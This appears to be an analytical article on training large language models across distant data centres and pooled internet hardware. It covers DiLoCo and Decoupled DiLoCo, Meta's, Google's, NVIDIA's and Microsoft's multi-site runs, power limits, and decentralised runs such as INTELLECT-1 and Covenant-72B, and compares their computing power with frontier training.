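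In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model with eight replicas, the new way of merging scored higher than the older one on image tests, averaging 37.6 instead of 34.2, and barely changed the text score. With 16 replicas, it raised the image score from 28.2 to 33.6 and the text score from 52.7 to 54.5. The 16-replica model still did slightly worse than models trained with fewer replicas, but the new method avoided much of the loss in performance. Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 comes from the older method, so it may overstate the penalty for a developer who uses the newer one.

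### Decoupled DiLoCo

The versions described so far require the replicas to synchronize, so if one breaks down or runs slowly, the others have to wait for it at the next exchange. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes this wait. Its main purpose is to handle hardware failures, which become routine when a run uses hundreds of thousands of chips, but the design also suits training across distant sites.

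Each replica belongs to a "learner", a group of chips that trains at its own pace and doesn't normally communicate with other learners. A central synchroniser, running on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, holds the shared version of the weights. At each step the synchroniser collects one of the model's 24 fragments from whichever learners are available, merges the copies, applies the outer optimiser and sends the result back. The learners keep training in the meantime and adopt the new fragment about two steps later.

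The synchroniser needs a reply from only one learner before it can continue. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since their last update:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

A learner that has been offline for a long time rejoins by copying the current state from a healthy one, while the others keep training.

Loose coordination worked about as well as strict coordination in this experiment, but only when the synchroniser allowed some time for more learners to report. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two types of Google chip with different speeds. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time, and the model averaged 54.4 on text and 37.6 on images. When it went ahead after only one learner had reported, the chips were busy all the time, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7.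 The team then added a short grace period, in which the synchroniser used any spare time to let other learners report. The chips stayed fully busy, and the scores recovered to 55.3 and 37.0.

#### Measured quality

To compare quality, the team trained versions of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, with data parallelism and with eight decoupled learners. The table gives average scores on seven text tests and seven image tests for runs without hardware failures. The mixture-of-experts model uses 2.8 billion of its parameters for each token.

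| Model | Training tokens | Text: data-parallel | Text: decoupled | Images: data-parallel | Images: decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
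| Mixture of experts | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The team concludes that the two methods perform equally well, and the text results support this. On images, the decoupled models did slightly worse at all three sizes in the shorter runs, by 0.6 to 2.1 points, but the gap closed or reversed when training continued on a trillion tokens or more. This is encouraging for multi-site training, because developers usually train on far more text than the shorter runs used.

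The mixture-of-experts result surprised the team. Such a model learns badly if it sends most tokens to a few experts, so training includes a penalty for uneven use. Each decoupled learner can balance expert use only over its own share of the data. Even so, the scores were about the same, and a larger model with 3.8 billion active parameters gave a similar result.

The team also gave the 5-billion-parameter models a light version of the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. The decoupled model then scored lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) and much higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8), while the scores on multilingual questions and programming were close. Gaps this wide in opposite directions are more likely to be due to chance than to the method.

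Acker and colleagues did not match these results in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). Their version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than data parallelism did. Google's team takes this as a sign that the method has to work well in pre-training, because later training won't repair the gap. The result also suggests that the model's quality depends a good deal on how DiLoCo is implemented.

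#### Simulated failures

The best-known result for Decoupled DiLoCo comes from a simulation, in which it kept chips doing useful work 88% of the time under heavy failures, compared with 58% for data parallelism. The simulation assumed 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

The 58% is for an "elastic" system, which reorganises itself after a failure and continues with fewer chips. Without that ability, data parallelism reaches only 27%. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, uses the 27% figure in its chart. With 150,000 simulated chips, the method's advantage over the elastic system is much smaller, at 98% against 88%.

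The team measured the effect on quality, by contrast, by training real models and making learners drop out and return according to the simulated record of failures. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images, almost the same as without failures.

If the simulation is roughly right, dividing a very large run into loosely connected parts could speed it up. At 1.2 million chips, the decoupled system gets about 1.5 times as much useful work from the same hardware, enough to cancel a 1.5-fold penalty for using eight replicas. But the failure rate is the team's assumption, and the benefit comes from dividing the chips into independent groups, whatever the distance between them, so the owner of a single giant data centre could get it too.

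#### Bandwidth, simulated and real

The figures of 0.84 Gb/s for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gb/s for data parallelism are also simulated. They are the bandwidths at which the chips spend 95% of their time computing, for a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centres with one-second steps. With 16-bit values, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gb/s, a sixtieth of what data parallelism needs. Rounding the values to four bits reduces this by another factor of four.

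The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model over real distances, using eight learners: three in the western United States, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the links between the regions carried 2 to 5 Gb/s, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. One fragment of such a model averages about 500 million values, or 8 gigabits at 16 bits each, and would take 1.6 to 4 seconds to send at those speeds. The exchanges fitted reliably within one training step, so the run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in one data centre.

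Douillard also reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation over the same links. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company that planned to use data parallelism between regions would first install much more bandwidth. The run took almost no longer than training in a single data centre, which is a more informative comparison. The published results for this run concern its speed, so the evidence on quality still comes from the smaller models.

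Needing little communication also makes it easier to use spare chips wherever they are. In another experiment, the team imitated a day-night cycle in which extra learners joined a run at some times and left at others. With Decoupled DiLoCo, doubling the number of learners during the busier periods cut the training time by a quarter. With data parallelism, the run gained nothing because it took too long to move the model to the new chips and exchange gradients with them. This flexibility would help an owner whose chips are scattered among many sites, provided that all the chips can reach the synchroniser.

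### Larger models and longer distances

Google's training run of a 12-billion-parameter model stayed within the United States, but at the same bandwidth a greater distance would add little time to each exchange. A signal takes 70 milliseconds to travel through 14,000 km of fibre, about a third of the way round the world, while one fragment of that model takes between 1.6 and 4 seconds to send.

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading ones. The largest training run in Google's quality comparisons was the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, it took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, whereas Grok 4 took some 17,000 times as much. DiLoCo's penalty for using eight replicas fell from 3.9% to 1.1% as models grew from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is 280 times larger than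 the largest model in that series, and the trend may not continue to that size. Google's quality tests also used no more than 16 replicas, so they provide little evidence about training across hundreds of small clusters.

DiLoCo also requires every cluster to hold a complete copy of the model. During training, the optimiser keeps two additional numbers for each parameter, so a cluster joining the run has to load three times as much data as the model alone. At two bytes per number, this is about 2.4 TB for Llama 3.1 405B, which would fill the memory of 30 H100 chips before any computing began. The 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's design would fill about 5,400 chips. DiLoCo greatly reduces the bandwidth needed between clusters, but not the minimum size of a useful cluster.

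Pipeline parallelism avoids this requirement because each site holds only some of the layers. The sites must send each other large volumes of intermediate results, but compression can reduce these too. Epoch AI describes a method from Pluralis Research, called Protocol Models, that restricts the results to a small set of possible directions, which shrinks them by a factor of up to 100. Pluralis has used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters. For a group of owners whose clusters are too small to hold a frontier model, this research is more relevant than DiLoCo, but it has produced much less evidence so far.

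## How large companies train across buildings and regions

The full-scale evidence on multi-site training comes from companies that already train their largest models in several buildings at once. It mostly concerns a more conventional method than DiLoCo. In the runs whose methods are public, the replicas synchronise at every step, as they would in a single data hall.

### Meta's runs across buildings

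Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building. For Llama 4 it used more than 100,000, in several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company divided the work. Each building contains several zones, which are large groups of chips on a shared fast network. Tensor and expert parallelism stay inside one zone, as does context parallelism, which splits a long text among chips. Pipeline parallelism runs between zones in the same building, and only data parallelism runs between buildings.

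Data parallelism suits the longest links because the chips can send most of its traffic while they are computing. In the second half of each step, the chips compute the gradient for the last layer first and work back towards the first layer. They send each layer's gradient as soon as it is ready, while they compute the gradient for the layer before it. Only the first layer's gradient has to be sent after the computation has finished.

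With this arrangement, 11.3% of the run's traffic crossed between buildings. Ninety-nine percent of messages took at most 40 microseconds inside a building and at most 85 between buildings. The extra 45 microseconds is negligible beside a training step, which took about six seconds for Llama 3.1. Congestion was, if anything, rarer between buildings, where switches marked under 0.01% of packets as delayed by heavy traffic, compared with 0.05% inside buildings. Li and colleagues report high chip utilisation but give no figure.

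Meta's runs do not fit the second premise of the separation argument, that training needs constant coordination among all its chips. The chips that need constant coordination sit in the same zone. The buildings need to synchronize only once per step, and most of the messages this requires can tolerate delay. Because the buildings still synchronize at every step, the result is mathematically equivalent to training in a single cluster, so adding chips in other buildings does not reduce the model's quality.

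These buildings had good links and were close together, probably around 10 km apart. Engineers describe such a link by the ratio of its capacity to what the chips could send if they all transmitted across it at full speed. Meta's links between buildings ranged from about 1:3 to 1:8.

Li and colleagues cut the bandwidth in stages to 1:16 on small test clusters to see how a worse link would affect training. The first test used a 17-billion-parameter dense model (one without experts) on 64 chips. With data parallelism between the emulated buildings, cutting the bandwidth to a sixteenth lengthened each step by at most about a quarter, judging by the scale of their chart. Data parallelism was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism at that ratio, although pipeline parallelism did better when the batch was small.

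A mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters, on 128 chips, gave the opposite result. Adding experts enlarges the gradient but not the intermediate results that a pipeline passes along. At 1:16 and with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism between buildings was 49% faster than data parallelism. So Meta's arrangement for Llama 4 isn't the best one for every model, and a developer with scarce bandwidth would have to reconsider which arrangement to use.

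That choice can matter more than the link. Li and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the fastest way to divide a model across a given network. At 1:16, its configuration trained the 40-billion-parameter model 2.19 times as fast as the configuration Meta's engineers had hand-tuned for production. Part of the slowdown on a poor link therefore comes from using a configuration designed for a good one.

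They also simulated the 100,000-chip run, again with a dense model. Cutting the bandwidth between buildings to a quarter of that in one of Meta's existing regions lengthened each step by at most about 10%. Raising the latency from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, equivalent to moving the buildings from 10 km apart to 200 km apart, had the following effects.

| Condition of the network | Longer step with data parallelism between buildings | Longer step with pipeline parallelism between buildings |
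|---|---|---|
| No packets lost | 7% | 10% |
| 0.02% of packets lost | 30% | 93% |

Lost packets slow transfers so much because the sender needs a round trip to discover the loss, then has to resend the missing packet and everything after it. Between Meta's regions, packets go missing more than 20 times as often as inside a building. Li and colleagues suggest sending some redundant data on very long links so that the receiver can fill small gaps itself. Another simulation, with 8,000 chips, showed that data parallelism can become very sensitive to latency if the software passes many small pieces of the gradient around a ring of 1,024 chips. Each step in that simulation involved 62 exchanges, rather than the idealised single exchange in the usual arithmetic.

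Meta has stayed with methods that leave the trained model unchanged. Li and colleagues write that they will consider DiLoCo and similar methods once these are ready for production, so Meta's record doesn't show how well they work.

Meta's newest cluster, Prometheus, is larger but more compact. Hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings in New Albany, Ohio, work as one machine, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). Meta trained its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, on the cluster's first phase. It plans to expand the cluster to about a million chips.

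Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85% in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. Goodput is the share of a system's normal training speed that remains after failures and recoveries. The runs were interrupted on average once every 47,000 chip-hours, which would be every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 chips. Meta has since raised that average to 54,000 chip-hours, but a job on a million chips would still stop about every three minutes. At this size, machine failure looks like a harder problem than the distance between neighbouring buildings.

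### Two data centres 1,000 km apart

NVIDIA tested a much longer link in 2025. It first ran Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in an Oracle data centre in Chicago, then on the same number of chips split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The chips achieved 51% of their theoretical peak speed at the single site and 49% across the two, so the split run kept about 96% of the single-site throughput.

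A signal needs about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre and back. NVIDIA measured 21 milliseconds, presumably because the cable doesn't run straight and the equipment along it adds delay. The run lost only 4% of its speed, because the software used the long link sparingly. The chips at each site first added up their gradients, so that each chip held the total for one slice of the model. Each chip then exchanged that total with the other site, and the chips at each site shared the combined result locally. The long link carried one summed gradient in each direction instead of a separate gradient for every replica. The software also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing. In Meta's bandwidth tests, a similar two-stage exchange made steps about 7% faster at 1:16.

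A year earlier, in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) had calculated a round trip of 43.2 milliseconds between the east and west coasts of the United States. They expected this latency to be a serious obstacle to standard synchronous training. The delay in NVIDIA's test was about half that. If the sites exchange gradients in one round trip and each step takes five seconds, even the coast-to-coast delay would add less than 1% to the time per step.

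NVIDIA's test comes closest to a controlled comparison, since it changed only the location of the chips, not their number or the model. But the company sells the hardware and promotes the software involved, and it didn't publish the bandwidth between the sites. The test was also small. With thirty times as many chips, each training step would be much shorter, so the link would need up to thirty times the bandwidth unless the developer also enlarged the batch.

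### What Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have confirmed

The clearest account is Google's report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), which states that the largest, Ultra, trained in multiple data centres. Google split the model among the chips inside each "superpod" of 4,096 chips and used data parallelism between superpods. Meta later followed the same principle. According to the report, Google's network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training.

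Google trained Gemini 2.5 the same way, but with larger groups of 8,960 chips, again in multiple data centres (Gemini Team, 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). The model is a mixture of experts, a type for which Meta found data parallelism between buildings inefficient over poor links. Google used data parallelism anyway, which suggests that its links had ample bandwidth. Neither report gives the distance between the data centres, but Epoch AI describes those used for Gemini 2.5 as nearby buildings.

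*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5 and 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Ultra, the largest 1.0 model, also trained in several data centres, and the Gemini Team attributes the lost time in the 2.5 run to hardware failures, so the four-point drop should not be read as an effect of distance. About half of the lost time went on rearranging the job around failed chips and half on rare cases in which that didn't work. Failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Usually the system dropped the affected group of chips within tens of seconds and continued at about 97% of full speed until they recovered.

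OpenAI has confirmed much less. *Introducing GPT-4.5* mentions training on Microsoft "supercomputers", in the plural, without naming any sites. In a recorded discussion, transcribed in a page of notes called *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the run needed more computing power than before, which "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI had to use several. This is good evidence that dividing the work allowed a larger run than OpenAI could otherwise have attempted at the time. Tootoonchian didn't say how far apart the clusters were, and they may have been close together.

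Microsoft has made the most ambitious claims, though they are mostly about its network's capabilities rather than models already trained on it. In November 2025 it announced that its new Fairwater data centre in Atlanta was connected by dedicated fibre to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites supporting a single training job and says they will be able to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters.

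The announcement names no model that trained across both sites. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". The company also stresses that training now consists of many jobs, including reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. Two linked sites could divide those jobs without sharing a synchronous pre-training run.

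Microsoft still packs each site as tightly as it can. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light a key bottleneck, and the Atlanta building has two storeys so that racks can sit above one another, which shortens the cables. This is consistent with building sites 1,100 km apart, provided engineers keep the traffic that can't tolerate delay inside each building.

Google and Meta have trained leading models across several nearby buildings or data centres. Over distances of about 1,000 km, NVIDIA has run a test on 3,072 chips and Microsoft has a working network, but no developer has publicly named a leading model that it pre-trained over such a distance.

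### Electricity and land

Companies accept the extra complexity mainly because they can't get enough power in one place. Microsoft says the availability of land and power makes it "at this point necessary" to put a second training site far from the first. Li and colleagues likewise write that grid limits prevent single locations from supporting hundreds of thousands of chips in one synchronous job. That seems too strong, at least for a whole campus, since Meta now has that many chips at Prometheus in New Albany.

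Large sites are hard to power, according to Epoch AI. In the United States, a request to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build expensive lines for one customer because demand for AI could fall or the customer could go bankrupt. Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. A company can generate its own electricity, but when Epoch AI wrote, no AI data centre was planned with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

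Smaller sites can use generating capacity that already exists. Power companies build their grids for the hours of highest demand, so many plants are idle for most of the year. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres that cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. That capacity is scattered, so a company that wants a lot of it for one model has to build in many places. Local limits on data centres can also lead companies to spread out their sites.

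### A ten-gigawatt run on spare power

To see how far this could go, Epoch AI looked for gas power plants in the eastern United States that each had 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre beside each one. The resulting network of 23 sites, the one whose timing Epoch AI worked out, would have more than 10 gigawatts of power, enough for about 3.7 million chips. Those chips would have roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips in use when the article appeared. Epoch AI acknowledges that these particular plants probably couldn't spare that much power, and uses them to indicate what is available in their areas.

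The table breaks down the network's $410 million and sets it beside the other costs.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of cable, with materials, at about $60,000 per km | $290 million |
| Optical switches, 240 at each site | $120 million |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

Even if the cable and switches cost ten times Epoch AI's estimate, they would take up less than 2% of the budget. Synchronisation would add at most five days to a 100-day run, so neither cost nor time seems to rule out the plan.

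Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to build larger single sites first, up to several gigawatts, and to spread out when they can find no more power in one place. Every long link adds a possible point of failure. Dozens of sites need separate permits, workers and materials, and a cable that crosses state lines needs its own permits. A single site is also a safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any method that distant sites can run, while a future method that needs more communication might work only at a single site. However, current trends favour dispersal, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation need less coordination than pre-training.

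Companies' actions since then mostly fit this forecast. Meta is concentrating about a million chips in New Albany. But Microsoft moved earlier than the forecast implies, linking its first two Fairwater sites as soon as the second opened.

### More computing power for one model

When clusters have good links, training across them can be faster than training at one site, even though the links cause some delay. The largest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's network would have 800 megawatts, about 8% of the total. By linking all 23, a developer could put about twelve times as much computing power into one model as that site could provide alone, even after the 5% delay. Linking two equal sites is faster than using one unless it wastes more than half of the chips' time, and in NVIDIA's test it wasted about 4%.

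This holds when the alternative is a smaller cluster. If a company could have the same chips at one site, spreading them out would only add cost and delay, which is why companies still build the largest sites they can. More computing power may also bring less progress than it used to. In the discussion of GPT-4.5, one speaker said that OpenAI had previously been limited mainly by computing power but had begun to run short of suitable data for some purposes.

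The companies' success with Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 also doesn't show how well a leading model would train if a government forced clusters apart. The companies chose sites large enough to hold whole replicas, laid the fibre they needed, and could have delayed a run until the network was ready. They also have little reason to publicise runs that went badly. A government could impose small sites or slow links that no developer would have chosen. Meta's bandwidth cuts come closer to that situation, but they involved at most 128 real chips.

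Microsoft's 120,000-mile fibre network for AI shows that companies value connections between sites. The loss from strict separation would depend heavily on where a rule drew the boundary of a cluster. A rule that separated campuses would still let Meta train on a million chips in New Albany, but one that separated buildings would split its Prometheus cluster there into much smaller machines.

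## Models trained over the public internet

The best observational support for the argument that separating clusters would slow artificial general intelligence comes from pooled training, where the owners can't lay cable between their machines and can leave at any time. Pooled projects have trained working language models, but always with far less computation than the leading models of the day. It is harder to tell how much of that shortfall comes from the links between clusters and how much from having so few chips.

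### INTELLECT-1 and its timing

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was the first model with 10 billion parameters to be trained on pooled hardware. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes 42 days of training on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Thirty approved contributors lent servers with eight H100s each, and up to 14 servers ran at once. The replicas used DiLoCo and exchanged updates every 100 steps as 8-bit values, which cut traffic about 400-fold.

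INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's first LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1 with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 with 13 billion. INTELLECT-1 did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Epoch AI puts its general ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventional model trained with a similar amount of computation.

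In each round the chips computed for 38 minutes and then synchronised. The exchange took longer as the servers spread out.

| Location of the servers | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% |

Bandwidth explains most of these times. Ten billion 8-bit values take up 80 gigabits, and exchanging them among 14 servers requires sending at least about 149 gigabits over each server's link. That takes 37 seconds at 4 Gb/s, the fastest connection in the run, and five minutes at 500 Mb/s, the slowest. Jaghouar and colleagues also found that their private-network software slowed traffic between continents, so better software could have removed part of the delay.

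In Epoch AI's global case, each 45-minute round consists of about 38 minutes of computing and 7 minutes of synchronisation, so the chips are busy 84% of the time. If synchronisation ran while the chips computed, as in Streaming DiLoCo, a round would take 38 minutes and training would finish 16% sooner, saving six and a half days out of 42.

A developer could instead use the spare time to train a larger model. With full overlap, an exchange can last 38 minutes before it delays anything, so it might seem that the model could be 38 ÷ 7 = 5.4 times as large. But by the Chinchilla rule, a model n times larger takes n² times as much computation, so finishing on schedule takes n² times as many chips. Epoch AI assumes that the batch grows as n^0.3, so the computing time per round changes by a factor of n × n^0.3 ÷ n², which is 1 ÷ n^0.7. The exchange, meanwhile, takes n times as long. The two times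 are equal when

38 ÷ n^0.7 = 7 × n

This gives n ≈ 2.7. Epoch AI's main estimate is more cautious: a model twice as large, trained with four times as much computation.

### Protocol Models and Consilience 40B

Most home computers can't hold the full copy of the model that DiLoCo needs, so Pluralis Research splits the model into a pipeline across computers and compresses the results they pass along, using its Protocol Models method. Snewin calculates in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the results for one passage of about 4,000 tokens would take 5 seconds to cross a 100 Mb/s link uncompressed and 0.05 seconds compressed.

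Epoch AI counts Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model among the three largest pooled runs up to the end of 2025. Pluralis also opened a run called Node-0 to the public. Its 303 participants trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips, but in just over three weeks they processed only 36 billion tokens, about a quarter of the amount that is optimal under the Chinchilla rule. Machines dropped out so often that in some exchanges a participant averaged its update with only 10% of its peers.

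Nous Research trained Consilience 40B with its DeMo optimiser, again with approved participants only. Training the 40-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compared it against INTELLECT-1, and Consilience scored lower on all seven tests despite using more compute. Its 24.2% on MMLU is no better than guessing, since each question has four options. The Consilience model tested was from the project's first run, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the optimiser, the data and the other training choices.

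### Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues' own model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Participants didn't need approval, but each needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Bittensor, a blockchain network, provided the system for rewarding them. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each round, which was limited to 20 participants.

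Each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits. Sending the position of each value took another 12 bits. A block of 4,096 values therefore shrank from 131,072 bits at full precision to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a factor of 146. Exchanging values every 30 steps instead of every step cut the traffic by another factor of 30.

Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time computing. That was a higher share than in INTELLECT-1, whose model was one-seventh the size. Lidin and colleagues give each node's bandwidth as at most 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down. But even after compression, an update to 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which would take over two minutes to upload at 110 Mb/s, and that is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. The real links were probably several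 times faster, or the limits applied to each chip.

The table compares Covenant-72B with two models of similar size that trained in ordinary clusters. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
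| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 on two. It used a little over half as much training text as Llama 2, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the models learned from different data. Covenant-72B's final phase used a selected mixture of instructions, code and mathematics. Better data could have hidden a loss of quality caused by the compressed exchanges. The results do show that a pooled run can produce a competent model of this size. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

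### Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B

The best-documented run since then, reported by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*, was smaller. It trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Contributors supplied 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips, and up to about 60 took part at a time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet speed held steady at about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of nominal computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as an ordinary H100 cluster.

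To isolate the effect of unreliable machines, Pluralis also trained a reference model in a dedicated cluster, with the same compression, for a little under half as many steps. It reached a slightly lower loss. Around step 40,000 of the public run, many contributors left at once and the loss jumped, but it recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Because both models used compression, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of compression.

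Pluralis supplied much of the hardware. It ran 44 machines of its own, and only these ran the first and last stages of the pipeline, which held 30% of the computing power. Half of the contributors' machines had more than 500 GB of memory, which suggests that they were rented servers rather than typical home computers. The whole pool's nominal speed was equal to that of about 40 H100s.

Macrocosmos's Orion-100B, with 100 billion parameters, is larger than any of these models. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an "early pretraining run" in 16 pipeline stages, at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data-centre setup. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the run used 48 A100 chips, an older NVIDIA model, in five American data centres. At the 30% of peak speed that Cruz reports, those chips would need more than three years to match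 Covenant-72B's total computation, so this is unlikely to have been the largest pooled run by total FLOP. It is still good evidence that a pipeline of this size can run over the internet.

### How far behind pooled training is

| Model | Who took part | Parameters | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 30 approved contributors | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² |
| Node-0 | 303 participants | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
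| Consilience 40B | approved contributors | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | at least 70, without approval | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributed machines, plus Pluralis's own | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² |

Training Grok 4 took roughly a thousand times as much computation as training Covenant-72B. Epoch AI reported a similar gap in December 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished. It also found that the computation used in the largest pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. A 1,000-fold gap would close in five years and a 2,000-fold gap in five and a half, the time Epoch AI estimated.

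Growth in the first year has fallen short of the trend. Twenty-fold growth from the largest runs of 2025 would produce a pooled run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, but the largest published total is still Covenant-72B's, at about a twentieth of that. One year is limited evidence, and a single large run could bring growth back to the trend.

To judge how far the growth could go, Epoch AI looked at two networks that had already gathered large amounts of hardware. The first, Folding@home, used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins for medical research and peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 but well short of the compute used to train Grok 4.

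The second is Bitcoin. Epoch AI values the miners' equipment and sites at about $30 billion, enough to build roughly one gigawatt of AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is much less than Long's comparison in watts suggests, because mining hardware costs far less per watt than AI hardware. Epoch AI's figures imply that the Bitcoin network draws about 14 gigawatts and costs about $2 billion per gigawatt. The data centres and chips in Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt training network cost about $24 billion per gigawatt.

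From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that pooled networks could become 30 to 3,000 times faster. Covenant-72B's settings fit that range. They imply about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with 20 participants, and Folding@home's peak was 30 times that. (Epoch AI's article also puts the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷, which would leave much less room and looks like a slip by a factor of ten.)

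Epoch AI thinks the rapid growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, pooled runs would reach even the Bitcoin-sized limit of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in under three years. By then, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would be about fifteen times larger than that limit. Either way, Epoch AI's conclusion that pooled projects will probably not catch up this decade holds.

### Why the gap is so large

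Slow links, unreliable machines and distrust between strangers all waste computing power. In the Covenant-72B run, waiting for exchanges of updates wasted an estimated 6%. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, 1.44 times as many as the 16.9 whose updates the run used. Some of the others were reserves for anyone who left, and the system rejected the rest because their updates looked poor or copied. By Epoch AI's rule for DiLoCo, dividing the work among 20 replicas might lose another factor of 1.8 in quality, though Covenant's newer method may do better.

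These losses multiply to a factor of less than three, so removing all of them would still have left Covenant-72B nearly 400 times behind Grok 4. The rest of the gap comes from a shortage of chips. Covenant-72B had an average of 16.9 participants with eight B200s each, or about 135 chips. That is equal to some 300 H100s, while the largest data centres had about 300,000.

Epoch AI also considers the main uncertainty to be how much hardware pooled projects can gather. It expects engineering to overcome the problems of unreliable machines and trust, and a combination of compression methods to keep bandwidth from limiting pooled runs any time soon. Covenant-72B's training record supports Epoch AI's focus on hardware, as Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the learning-rate schedule when fewer participants joined than they had planned for.

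Pluralis-8B had the opposite problem. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, but only 208 of them got in, mostly because the run was already at its cap of 60, which kept the exchanges stable. Pluralis also chose not to add machines to the last stage of the pipeline, although that stage was slowing the others, because more replicas would have drifted further apart. So more chips don't automatically make a pooled run faster. But even if every applicant had joined, the pool would have equalled only a few hundred H100s.

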